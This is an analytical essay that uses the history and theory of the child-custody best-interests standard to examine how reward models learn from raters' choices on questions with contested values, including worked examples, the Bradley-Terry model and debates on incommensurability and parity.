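# Training reward models on values with no settled answer, such as a child's best interests

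## The best-interests standard and how reward models learn from raters

The best-interests standard is the legal rule that a decision about a child should be whatever is best for that child. American courts use it to decide where a child will live after the parents separate, and a United Nations treaty extends it to almost everything a state does that affects children. A reward model is trained on ratings to score outputs, and its scores are then used to train another model. AI companies use reward models to teach chatbots which answers people prefer.

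Judges in custody cases and raters (the people or models that judge a chatbot's outputs) both have to choose the better of two options. For some questions, there may be no ground truth, meaning no correct answer independent of the rater against which to check the choice. Lawyers have argued about this problem for fifty years and tried several ways around it, so custody law is a useful guide to what can go wrong when raters score such questions.

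### From the father's right to the child's interests

English common law gave the father custody unless someone showed him to be physically or mentally unfit. Moskowitz (1978), in *Divorce-Custody Dispositions*, explains the rule as the counterpart of the father's duty to support his children. A court had no reason to consider the child's welfare unless another adult challenged the father's fitness. American judges were less strict, and some gave custody to the spouse who was not at fault, on the theory that someone who behaved badly in a marriage would also be a bad parent.

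The father's claim to custody weakened slowly. In 1830 a Maryland court, in *Helms v. Franciscus*, affirmed that a father was the rightful guardian of his infant children but left a baby with its mother. In England the writer Caroline Norton, whose husband had kept her from her children, campaigned for the Custody of Infants Act 1839, which let a mother petition for custody of her children up to the age of seven. Johnson (2005), in *The Best Interest Standard*, counts the Act among the first official steps towards a preference for mothers.

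*Chapsky v. Wood*, a Kansas case of 1881, went further. A father sued to recover his daughter, whom her parents had given to an aunt in early infancy. The state's supreme court left the girl with the aunt. It held that a parent's right to custody is not absolute in the way a property right is, and that the child's welfare is the paramount consideration. Moskowitz treats the case as the first statement of the modern standard.

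Once courts had declared that the child's welfare decided custody, they mostly agreed that it required placing the child with the mother. Under the "tender years" doctrine, a young child went to her unless she was unfit. A Missouri court wrote in 1938 that there was "but a twilight zone between a mother's love and the atmosphere of heaven". California kept a statutory version of the doctrine until 1970. According to *Judging the Best Interests of the Child* (Artis, 2004), the doctrine was the law in most states until the late 1960s.

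Like many short histories, *Child Custody Revisited* (Mnookin, 2014) presents custody law as a neat sequence: paternal preference, fault, maternal preference and, from the 1970s, a neutral best-interests standard. That is a fair account of the rules judges applied, but the phrase "best interests" is older than the maternal preference, which grew out of it. Even the father's right had defenders who argued from the child's good. Johnson describes their reasoning that the father had the money and that nature had supposedly given him the greater tenderness. The wording therefore changed little over a century, even though the answer it was used to support reversed.

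In the 1970s, courts began to decide what was in a child's best interests without presuming which parent should win. Mnookin attributes the change to no-fault divorce, changing ideas about sex roles and the women's movement. Johnson counts at least twenty states that had declared the maternal preference unconstitutional by 1981, and every state has since replaced it. Similarly, according to *On Gestation and Motherhood*, the Children Act 1989 weakened the mother's default claim in England by making the child's welfare the court's "paramount consideration".

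Old presumptions can persist after the legal standard changes, though. Artis interviewed 25 trial judges in Indiana, where the statute is explicitly neutral between the parents, and more than half of them voiced support for the tender years doctrine during the interview. Artis also looked at rulings by nine of the judges, which mostly matched what they had said. The sample is small, from one state, and more than twenty years old, but it is evidence against assuming that neutral wording produces neutral decisions.

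### A treaty and two lists of factors

Article 3 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) says that in all actions concerning children by courts, welfare institutions, administrative authorities and legislatures, "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration". The word "a" leaves room for other considerations. According to the official interpretation, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 14* (2013), the child's interests rank above ordinary considerations, but an authority may still have to weigh them against the rights of parents, other children or the public. The treaty uses stronger wording for adoption, "the paramount consideration". When a court allots parental responsibilities, the committee wants the interests of the particular child to be the only criterion.

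The committee's procedure for determining a child's best interests is to identify the elements relevant to the case, decide what each one means concretely, and weigh them against one another. The elements include the child's own views, the child's identity and the preservation of family ties. The committee describes its list as neither complete nor ranked, so whoever decides the case must do the weighing. It defends this flexibility by saying that children and their circumstances differ. It also admits that the flexibility has let parents use the concept to defend their own interests in custody disputes and governments use it to justify racist policies.

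National legislatures have mostly done the same thing in more detail. Minnesota is a good example because it had a simpler rule and gave it up. In 1985 the state's supreme court adopted a preference for the primary caretaker, meaning the parent who had done most of the looking after. The legislature rejected that rule and brought back the best-interests standard, as Scott and Emery recount in *Gender Politics and Child Custody* (2014). The present text, in Minnesota Statutes' *Custody and Support of Children on Judgment* (2025), has twelve factors. They include:

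- what the child needs, from physical and emotional care to culture and religion, and how each proposed arrangement would serve those needs and the child's development;
- the reasonable preference of a child who is mature enough to have a reliable one;
- any domestic abuse, and what it implies for parenting and for the child's safety;
- the history and nature of each parent's part in caring for the child;
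- the effect of changes to home, school and community;
- the benefit of maximizing the child's time with both parents.

A Minnesota judge must make detailed findings on all twelve factors and explain how each one led to the decision. The judge may not use one factor to the exclusion of the rest, or prefer a parent solely because of gender. If either parent asks for joint legal custody, the court presumes that it is best for the child, but if there has been domestic abuse between the parents, the court presumes that joint custody is not. Either side can rebut these presumptions with evidence. When two fit parents disagree about where the child should mainly live, the judge has to decide from the list of factors, which have no set weights.

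French judges get even less guidance. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes the considerations in the Civil Code, such as previous arrangements, the child's wishes and the parents' capacities, as purely indicative, with no method for ranking them. Zambrano presents Minnesota's system as more structured, and judges there do have to give reasons for each factor. But the weighing itself doesn't seem more structured, since neither legislature has told its judges how much a settled home is worth against a better school.

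There is a respectable case for leaving the weights out. *Discretion, Rules, and Law* (Schneider, 1991) uses the example of the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act, a model law whose short list of factors reflects standard American practice. Schneider defends some of the discretion that such lists allow, arguing that family life is so varied and personal that it is extremely hard to write rules that are both clear and just. Schneider hopes that courts and legislatures will write rules where a pattern of similar cases emerges and otherwise accept discretion.

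### Protecting a child and settling a dispute

Judges use the language of best interests for two quite different purposes, which Mnookin (1975) distinguished in *Child-Custody Adjudication* as child protection and private dispute settlement.

In child protection, the state enforces a minimum standard of parental behaviour. The typical case is a neglect proceeding in a juvenile court, with the government as the opposing party, and social workers may supervise the child for years afterwards. Mnookin warned in the 2014 restatement that a vague standard could lead officials to remove children from their parents too readily. The UN committee accordingly treats separation as a last resort, for when a child is in danger of imminent harm or separation is otherwise necessary.

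In a private dispute, two people, usually the parents, cannot agree on how to share responsibility for a child. The state provides a forum, and the judge typically has no further role after ruling. Here a vague standard does a different kind of harm by making outcomes hard to predict, which may encourage people to litigate.

Article 9 of the Convention gives two examples of cases in which a decision to separate a child from a parent may be necessary: abuse or neglect, and the residence of a child whose parents live apart. These are very different questions. People broadly agree about what is very bad for a child, so if one home carries a substantial risk of serious harm and the other does not, choosing between them doesn't require a theory of child development. Mnookin calls such cases easy, but only if just one of the claimants is both well known to the child and no danger to the child.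 A dispute between two fit parents who each offer something the other cannot does not meet that condition.

Judges rule on few disputes of this second kind. In a study of Californian divorces by Mnookin and the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby, judges decided only 14 of 933 cases. The standard also influences settlements, because parents consider what a judge would probably order.

### How a reward model learns from raters

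Engineers start by having a chatbot write two answers to a prompt and asking a rater which is better. Comparing is easier than scoring because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, but would struggle to say whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs (*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022).

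The reward model, written r, is usually a language model itself, altered so that it puts out a single number for an answer where it would otherwise put out text. The engineers have no correct numbers to train it on. They have the raters' choices, and they need an assumption that connects choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under it, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

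1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two scores are equal, this probability is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73%; by 2, about 88%; and by 5, more than 99%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair in which a rater chose A, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability above. If r scores A 2 points above B, the loss is about 0.13 and the program changes the parameters only slightly. If r scores B 2 points above A, the loss is about 2.13, and the program shifts the parameters to raise A's score relative to B's. After training on many thousands of pairs, r can score answers that no rater has read.

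Engineers then use r to train a second model, the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, r scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the chatbot's original behaviour, because a chatbot trained hard on r alone tends to produce strange answers that score well but that people dislike. They may then collect new comparisons of the improved chatbot's answers, refit r and repeat the process.

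Human raters are slow and expensive, so many ratings now come from models, called LLM judges. An LLM judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output, much like a custody statute's list of factors. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote a rubric for each question, and an LLM judge scored the answers against it. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately, and a weighted sum of the results became the reward. In another, it considered all the criteria together and gave one overall score. Both versions used the score directly in training, without a separately fitted r.

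*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a related method that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used for its Kimi K2 model. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, which have no answer key, the model compared pairs of its own answers using rubrics. Nobody had to read each answer, but people still wrote some of the criteria or chose the model that wrote them, so human judgement about what makes an answer good had moved to an earlier stage.

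### Two plans for one child

Suppose two separated parents each propose a living arrangement for their child. Under Plan 1, the child lives mainly with parent A, who has provided most of the care, and keeps the same home and school. Under Plan 2, the child lives mainly with parent B, near a better school. Both parents are fit and neither plan puts the child in danger, so this is a private dispute that doesn't involve child protection.

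A judge in Minnesota would find support for Plan 1 in two factors, the history of each parent's care and the effect of changes to home and school. The better school would count under a third factor, the child's needs and development. The judge would write findings on all the factors and then have to decide which mattered more.

Suppose someone describes both plans to a chatbot and asks which is better. The chatbot produces two accurate, well-written answers, one recommending Plan 1 for the sake of continuity and the other recommending Plan 2 for the sake of the school. Raters choose between them. They can check whether an answer has mixed up the parents or invented a fact about the child, but not which plan is better for the child. On the critics' view of custody law, that question may have no single correct answer. The training data records both kinds of judgement in the same way, as a rater's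 choice of one answer over another.

A judge who leans towards the better school affects the families who come before that court. If the reward model r gives higher scores to answers that favor the better school, the chatbot trained on it will tend to give that advice to every parent who asks.

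## Why the best outcome for a child can be indeterminate

A question is indeterminate when the facts and the standards people agree on do not determine one correct answer. In 1975 the law professor Robert Mnookin argued that judges usually face such a question when they apply the best-interests standard. He divided the judge's task into parts, and a rater comparing two pieces of advice about a child faces the same parts, so his argument applies to raters too.

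### Mnookin's argument, premise by premise

Mnookin treated the custody decision as a problem of rational choice in which the judge must pick the best of several possible arrangements for the child. To apply decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the judge would list the outcomes each arrangement could lead to, estimate the probability of each outcome, and give each a utility, a number for how good it would be for the child. The judge would then multiply each utility by its probability, add up the products for each arrangement, and choose the arrangement with the highest total. Mnookin used this method to show what a judge would need to know, and later stressed that he never thought judges actually worked this way.

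The judge needs a lot of information about the family. Mnookin, quoted by Schneider, wrote that judges often lack information about "even the most rudimentary aspects of a child's life with his parents". Schneider also cites Mary Ann Glendon, another critic of the standard, who pointed out that the court assesses the parents when the stress of separation is likely to have distorted family relations most.

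Even with a complete file, the judge would need a theory of how different ways of raising a child affect the result. Courts mostly work out what happened in the past, but a custody judge has to forecast. *An Off-Label Use of Parental Rights?* (Buss, 2014) explains that this forecast concerns psychological effects over a whole life. Mnookin found many competing theories of human behaviour and no consensus that any of them was correct. He cited the psychoanalyst Anna Freud, who admitted that such theories do not reliably predict what will happen to a particular child.

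Even a judge who could predict perfectly would still need the utilities, and so would have to decide whether the next few years count for more than adulthood, or whether to prefer happiness to virtue. Custody statutes don't specify the weights, and Mnookin saw no clear social consensus on them. David Chambers, another law professor in Schneider's survey, wrote that children's best interests, unlike distance or mass, have "no objective content".

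Mnookin concluded that what is best for a particular child is "usually indeterminate and speculative". The two adjectives rest on different premises. If everyone agreed on the utilities and the judge lacked only a good forecast, there would be a best arrangement, but any judgment about which one it was would be speculative. The question is indeterminate only because people do not agree on the utilities.

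### The two plans in numbers

Suppose everyone agrees on how to score the two custody plans, and that only stability and opportunity matter. Plan 1, staying put with parent A, scores 8 for stability and 5 for opportunity. Plan 2, the move to parent B and the better school, scores 5 for stability and 9 for opportunity. Let w be the weight on stability, between 0 and 1, so that opportunity gets 1 − w. The totals are:

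Plan 1: 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w

Plan 2: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

The two plans' scores are equal when w = 4/7, or about 0.57. A judge who gives stability more weight than that should choose Plan 1, and one who gives it less should choose Plan 2. With equal weights, Plan 2 scores 7 and Plan 1 scores 6.5. Whether w is 0.5 or 0.6 therefore determines where the child lives, but no further evidence about this family would show which weight is right.

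A different forecast can also reverse the result. The 9 for opportunity assumes the child settles at the new school. Suppose the score is 9 if the child settles and 3 if not, and let p be the chance of settling. The expected score is then 3 + 6p. With w at 0.5, Plan 2's total becomes 4 + 3p, which is higher than Plan 1's 6.5 only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. A judge who puts the chance at 90% would move the child, but one who puts it at 75% would not.

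When neither p nor w is fixed, Plan 2 wins if p is greater than (2 + w) / (6(1 − w)). At w = 0.2, a 46% chance of settling is enough. At w = 0.4 it takes 67%, and from w = 4/7 upwards even certainty does not put Plan 2 ahead. Two judges who agree that the chance is 75% will therefore rule differently if one has a w of 0.4 and the other 0.5, as will two judges who share a w of 0.4 but put the chance at 60% and 70%. An outsider who sees only the rulings cannot tell whether the judges disagree about p or about w. A reward model trained only on raters' choices has no more information than that outsider.

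The choice between plans can also be clear without exact values for p or the weights. If the evidence puts p between 20% and 60%, a judge with equal weights can choose Plan 1 without learning more. Likewise, if every defensible weight were above 4/7, people could disagree about the exact weight and still agree on the plan.

An indeterminate case need not be a tie, in which the child loses nothing whichever way the judge rules. With the original scores, someone whose w is 0.2 puts Plan 2 ahead by 8.2 to 5.6, and someone whose w is 0.9 puts Plan 1 ahead by 7.7 to 5.4, so each thinks the other's choice would be clearly worse for the child. Robert Burt, one of the critics Schneider surveys, compared the choice between two parents in a custody fight to one between "Tweedle-Dee and Tweedle-Dum". The phrase suggests a tie, but Burt was writing about how finely a court can tell parents apart.

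All of this assumes that stability and opportunity can be measured on one scale. Philosophers who think such goods are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for trading them off, would reject any such sums.

### Four sources of disagreement

When two raters disagree about advice on the two plans, there are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

| Source | Example | Would more data help? | Would better raters help? |
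|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | Will the child settle at the new school? | Partly | Yes, if they forecast better |
| Vague words | Does "stability" mean the same home, or a parent's steady income? | No, but a definition would | Only if they share a definition |
| Contested values | How much opportunity is worth a loss of stability? | No | No |
| Rater error | A rater mixes up the two parents | More ratings of the same item would | Yes |

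Some of the unknown facts, such as the length of the journey to school, are easy to look up. The forecast is harder, partly because a family lives through only one of the plans, so nobody learns how the child would have done under the other. Researchers who followed many families could still estimate how often children settle after a move like this one. That estimate would narrow the range for p but wouldn't determine its value for one child. Raters usually have less information than judges and may see only a few lines of description.

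A developer can define a vague word such as "stability" in the rubric, but the definition may not be neutral. If parent B has the steadier job, a rubric that equates stability with income favors parent B. The developer would then have settled part of the argument about values while appearing only to clarify the wording.

Contested values are the only one of the four problems that more data or skill would not solve. Child psychologists may know more than other people about p, but they have no special authority over w. Scott and Emery argue that custody evaluators lack the scientific knowledge to compare "incommensurable factors" when they make recommendations to courts. A developer could get agreement and cleaner-looking data by hiring only raters with similar values, but that choice of raters would determine the answer.

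Chambers proposed turning some of the value question into a factual one. The judge would consult the child's own view. For a child too young to have one, the judge would pick the kind of home that most children in a similar situation are happier with, both while they live there and when they look back. Researchers could at least try to find that out. But a child may hate a move at nine and be glad of it at twenty-five, and someone then has to decide which feeling counts. Chambers accepted that judges would still struggle to get the information and might find neither parent preferable.

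### Easy cases

Mnookin thought some custody disputes had a clear answer. In his easy cases, only one home puts the child at risk of serious harm, so the other home is better whatever the weights. If living with parent B would expose the child to violence, Plan 2 might score 1 for stability and 2 for opportunity. Its total would then be 2 − w, which is below Plan 1's 5 + 3w at every possible weight.

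The same test identifies comparisons that a reward model can safely learn from. If one answer tells a parent to leave a child with a violent adult and the other doesn't, raters with very different values should choose the same one. Not every child protection case is this clear. A neglected child's home may be far from good, but Mnookin noted that moving the child to an unfamiliar foster family can also bring serious risks.

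Mnookin based three rules for private disputes on judgements he thought were widely shared. A court should not give custody to anyone who would endanger the child. It should prefer a "psychological parent", an adult whom the child already experiences as a parent, over anyone else. Subject to those two rules, it should prefer natural parents to other people. None of the rules helps with the two plans, because both claimants are fit natural parents with a relationship to the child. Buss reports that Mnookin acknowledged this gap.

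Buss also points to a tension in the second rule. Mnookin argued that experts could not predict how a particular child would turn out, yet he took the idea of the psychological parent from a book that Anna Freud co-wrote. The objection is fair but limited. To prefer a familiar caregiver to a stranger, a court only has to believe that losing the caregiver is usually bad for a child, which is a much weaker claim than predicting how one child would fare in each of two good homes.

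### What Mnookin maintained in 2014

Mnookin reread his article nearly forty years later for a journal issue devoted to it, and stood by its premises about prediction and values. He observed that none of the other contributors disputed either premise. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scholars who write for an issue in someone's honour are a friendly audience.

Mnookin wrote in 2014 that mental-health professionals still could not accurately predict the long-term effects of different custody arrangements, and that many continued to make claims their science did not justify. He also did not think that statutory lists of factors had helped with the question of values, citing law professor Katharine Bartlett's finding that the lists include every factor that might matter and that most of the factors are subjective. *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?* (Emery and Emery,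 2014) reaches a similar view of legislatures, and traces their changing definitions of a child's best interests largely to tensions between advocates for fathers and advocates for mothers.

Mnookin also repeated his complaint that an indeterminate standard is unfair. Courts should decide like cases alike, but a judge applying such a standard may rule on unstated predictions and preferences that people might challenge if they heard them. He added an idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow deliberation. The recipe from decision theory requires slow thinking, but Mnookin argued that a standard that gives no answer encourages judges to go with a gut feeling about the parents.

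He later changed his mind about part of the third rule. In 1975 he had defended the preference for natural parents as an expression of broadly shared social values, but he had not considered two women who raise a child together from infancy when only one is the biological mother. By 2014 he doubted that any shared value supported preferring the biological mother, and he was sympathetic to treating both women as parents. He hesitated only over couples who could have married or arranged an adoption and had done neither. He cited surveys in which American support for adoption by same-sex couples had more than doubled in eighteen years. An answer can therefore stop being determinate when people no longer agree on the values behind it, and a developer who reuses old ratings is relying on the agreement that existed when raters made them.

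### The right-answer objection

Someone might reply that one plan could be better for the child whether or not people agree on it, and that they may disagree only because the answer is hard to find.

Legal philosophers have argued about a similar claim for decades. H. L. A. Hart held that judges have discretion when it is unclear whether a law applies. In a passage quoted on a University of Oxford Faculty of Law student blog (2024), he denied that such cases have "one uniquely correct answer to be found". In *No Right Answer?* (1978), Ronald Dworkin defended what he called the unpopular view that such cases may well have one.

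Dworkin imagined a law that invalidates "sacrilegious contracts" and a community split over whether a contract signed on a Sunday is sacrilegious. The split does not show that the question has no answer. Historians are unsure whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but nobody infers that there is no fact of the matter. Dworkin thought his opponents were also assuming that a statement of law can be true only if someone could demonstrate it once all the ordinary facts were known.

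Dworkin's argument against that assumption involves a game in which players debate things that Dickens never said about David Copperfield, such as whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth. The players cannot prove their claims, but they can give reasons, and they often agree about which reasons are stronger. A few questions, like David's blood type, have no answer because nothing in the novel bears on them. Dworkin thought law was similar. In his view, the right answer to a legal question follows from the best justification of the settled law, judged by how well it fits the existing rules and how good it is as political morality. Because a developed legal system has so many settled rules, he expected ties to be "so rare as to be exotic".

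That estimate does not transfer well to custody. Dworkin was discussing concepts such as a valid contract, where a judge has a duty to enforce a valid contract and a duty not to enforce an invalid one. "Which plan is better?" has a third possible answer, that the plans are equally good, just as "Is Tom a young man or an old man?" (Dworkin's own example) has the third possible answer that Tom is middle-aged. Also, ties are rare on Dworkin's account because an answer has so much settled law to fit. Custody statutes don't specify how much weight each factor should get, so the choice between two fit parents rests almost entirely on moral theory, and Dworkin allowed that moral theory might contain a "more problematic type of indeterminacy or incommensurability".

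His main point still holds. Mnookin's premise about values is that people lack a consensus, which cannot prove that neither plan is better. A later defence, *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis* (2016), adds that people who deny that there is a moral truth because nothing external demonstrates one are taking a moral position themselves, since to deny that an act is wrong is to call it permissible. By the same reasoning, a rater who marks the two plans as equally good, unlike one who answers "I can't tell", has made a judgement about the child and should give reasons for it.

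Mnookin and Dworkin can both be right, since a question may have a true answer even if no agreed standard identifies it. But a judge's critics could not use such an answer to show that the judge had made a mistake. *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (Dorf on Law, 2013) makes this objection to Hercules, the ideal judge in Dworkin's theory, who never has to persuade anyone. The post grants that right answers may be right regardless of how many people believe them, but calls this largely beside the point.

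### What a reward learner should do if there is a right answer

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer that recommends Plan 2. The Bradley-Terry model turns that split into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, regardless of why the raters disagree. The developer therefore needs other grounds for deciding what the disagreement means.

If one plan really is better and each rater independently has a 60% chance of identifying it, their disagreement is noise. A majority of 11 raters will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The developer should buy more ratings, give raters more time and information, and give more weight to the reliable ones. It would make sense to train on the majority's choice as a gold label, the single rating treated as ground truth.

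Until those ratings arrive, the developer is in much the same position as the judge described in Cox (2023), who is unsure which theory of judging is correct when the plausible ones point to different outcomes. One response is to average over the possible values of w. A developer who thinks the correct w is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 gets the same expected totals as at 0.5, and so slightly favours Plan 2, but would reverse that preference if better evidence supported doing so.

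If there is no right answer, the 60% describes only the raters. Asking 101 raters instead of 11 would measure that share more precisely but would not show which plan is better for the child, and a different group of raters might give 40%. The developer then has no basis for training the chatbot to recommend the majority's plan. It would be better to reward what an answer can get right or wrong, such as stating the facts about each parent accurately and explaining what the child would give up under each plan.

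A developer who sides with Dworkin still can't assume that a majority of raters will find the right answer. Majority voting works only if raters are better than chance and make their mistakes independently. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because most of them overrate good schools, a majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. To find out which raters to trust, the developer needs items with known answers. Those exist for plain facts and easy cases, but a rater who gets them right may have no special insight into how much stability is worth.

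The developer can give raters more information, clearer definitions and more time, and see whether they converge. If they do, much of the disagreement was probably about facts or words, or came from carelessness. If they stay divided, contested values are the more likely explanation. Continued disagreement wouldn't prove that there is no right answer, as Dworkin could point out, but the developer would have no way to get that answer from the ratings.

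## Values with no common scale and the limits of a single score

The totals for Plan 1 and Plan 2 depended on an exchange rate between stability and opportunity. With w at 0.5, a point of stability is worth one point of opportunity, and with w at 0.75, it is worth three. People who disagree about the rate may each have one in mind. But even a well-informed person thinking carefully about one child may be unable to name a rate, because no rate is correct.

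### Incommensurable, incomparable and on a par

Philosophers use "incommensurable" both for goods without a common scale and for the options that contain those goods. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls the result a "jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* defines two options as incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Even when the goods are incommensurable, some options are easy to rank because one offers more of each good.

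Two options are incomparable if no positive value relation holds between them, so people can only say how they are not related. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive relations, every incommensurable pair is also incomparable.

A judge who finds two plans incommensurable could have all the evidence and still deny both that one is better and that they are equal. An indifferent judge, by contrast, thinks the plans are equally good, and an uncertain judge thinks one may well be better and wants more evidence to find out which.

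Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth positive relation besides better, worse and equal. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal, but they don't seem beyond comparison. Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with one so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. Chang thinks that such a small difference between neighbours cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

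In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". A similar argument would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap no matter how many grains are removed one at a time.

The dispute matters to a judge because Chang holds that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. It matters less to a developer because a single score cannot represent either relation. Chang (2005) points out in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that one real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

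### The small-improvement test

Suppose parent A finds a way for the child to keep a much-loved piano teacher, which raises Plan 1's stability from 8 to 8.1. This new plan, Plan 1+, is better than Plan 1 because it offers a little more stability and no less opportunity. If Plans 1 and 2 were equally good, Plan 1+ would have to be better than Plan 2. But someone torn between the familiar home and the better school will probably still be torn after hearing about the piano teacher, in which case Plans 1 and 2 were not equally good.

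Chang uses a choice between coffee and tea to answer people who believe that every pair of options has a true ranking and that a torn person just doesn't know it. A drinker may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact the drinker could be missing. A custody judge knows less than the drinker, because forecasts about children are poor. But the example gives all the scores, so the judge could only be ignorant of the right value of w.

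The philosopher John Broome prefers to explain such cases by vagueness. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that Plan 1+ is better than Plan 2. A developer does not need to settle that debate, because a single score cannot express vagueness either.

Suppose for now that the reward model r scores the plans themselves. To show no preference between Plans 1 and 2, it must give them the same score, and it must also score Plan 1+ higher than Plan 1. Plan 1+ then scores higher than Plan 2 as well, the ranking the torn person refused to make.

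A developer might try to fix this by treating any gap of up to some threshold t as no preference. That can work for one improvement but not for two. Suppose the piano teacher raises stability to 8.1 and weekly visits to a grandmother raise it to 8.2. Each change makes Plan 1 clearly better, but neither settles the comparison with Plan 2. Each change must then add more than t to the score, so the original plan and the twice-improved one are more than 2t apart and cannot both be within t of Plan 2.

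The same problem arises when the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to raters' choices. Suppose raters split evenly between Plan 1 and Plan 2, 95% choose Plan 1+ over Plan 1, and about half choose Plan 1+ over Plan 2. The first two results imply score gaps of 0 and about 2.94, so the model predicts that 95% of raters will choose Plan 1+ over Plan 2. Because only about half do, no set of scores fits all three results.

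### A set of admissible weights

Another approach is to keep every weight that a reasonable person could defend. One plan then counts as better only if it has the higher total at every one of those weights. This matches a definition by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one.

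Suppose the admissible weights w run from 0.4 to 0.7. Plan 1's total minus Plan 2's is 7w − 4, and Plan 1+'s total minus Plan 2's is 7.1w − 4. Both differences are linear in w, so we need to check only the two ends of the range.

| Comparison | At w = 0.4 | At w = 0.7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 minus Plan 2 | −1.2 | +0.9 | Not ranked |
| Plan 1+ minus Plan 2 | −1.16 | +0.97 | Not ranked |
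| Plan 1+ minus Plan 1 | +0.04 | +0.07 | Plan 1+ is better |

The set of admissible weights reproduces all three of the torn person's judgements. A large enough change in Plan 1's stability would still settle the choice, because the plan would win at every admissible weight if its stability rose above 11 and lose at every one if it fell below about 6.7.

A range of values for each plan doesn't record which totals belong to the same weight. At these weights, Plan 1's total runs from 6.2 to 7.1 and Plan 1+'s from 6.24 to 7.17. If a plan is better only when its whole range lies above the other's, Plan 1+ no longer beats Plan 1. Chang makes a general version of this objection and proves that, on some plausible assumptions, only one rule for ranges could allow for parity. That rule compares the tops of the two ranges and then the bottoms. It would rank Plan 2, whose total runs from 6.2 to 7.4,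 above Plan 1, even though Plan 1 is ahead by 0.9 when w is 0.7.

Someone still has to decide which weights are admissible. If the range started at 0.6 instead of 0.4, Plan 1 would win outright. It is also hard to explain why a weight of 0.40 is defensible and 0.39 is not. Still, people who could never agree on one weight may be able to agree on a range.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. In reinforcement learning, this number is the reward.

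Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. They proved that a reward based only on the latest step can express those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
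- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options does not change which one is preferred.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two histories scales the difference between them by a fixed factor.

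The last axiom matters little when a chatbot's whole answer gets one score. The torn person violates completeness. Bowling and colleagues note that this axiom allows someone to be equally happy with an apple or a banana, but not to have no preference at all, not even indifference. Calling the torn person indifferent doesn't solve the problem, because indifference between Plan 2 and both versions of Plan 1 would violate transitivity.

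In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) base an objection on this theorem. They argue that a goal written as a reward function must obey the axioms, and that completeness rules out incomparable values. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. Abel worked on both papers, and the later one accepts the theorem. It recommends only that researchers know what they give up when they use a reward and be open to other ways of describing goals.

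### Hard choices and what raters' choices reveal

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents designed as optimizers cannot identify incommensurable options. One way such agents typically handle several objectives is to add them up with fixed weights. This assumes completeness, so every pair of options comes out ranked or tied.

Alternatively, the agent can list the Pareto-optimal options, those for which no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Plans 1 and 2 would both be on the list, but so would many options that are easy to rank. For example, a Plan 3 might score 8.1 for stability and only 1 for opportunity. Neither Plan 1 nor Plan 3 is better on both objectives, but Plan 1 has the higher total at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. The list doesn't distinguish this easy comparison from the hard one between Plans 1 and 2. Wang adds that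 the list also doesn't separate incommensurable options from equal ones.

Training on human choices does not supply the missing information. In Wang's example, someone chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. The person may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have found the choice hard and picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference by thinking it over. The choice looks the same in each case. Likewise, a rater who picks the answer recommending Plan 1 may have strong views about stability or may just want to move on to the next item.

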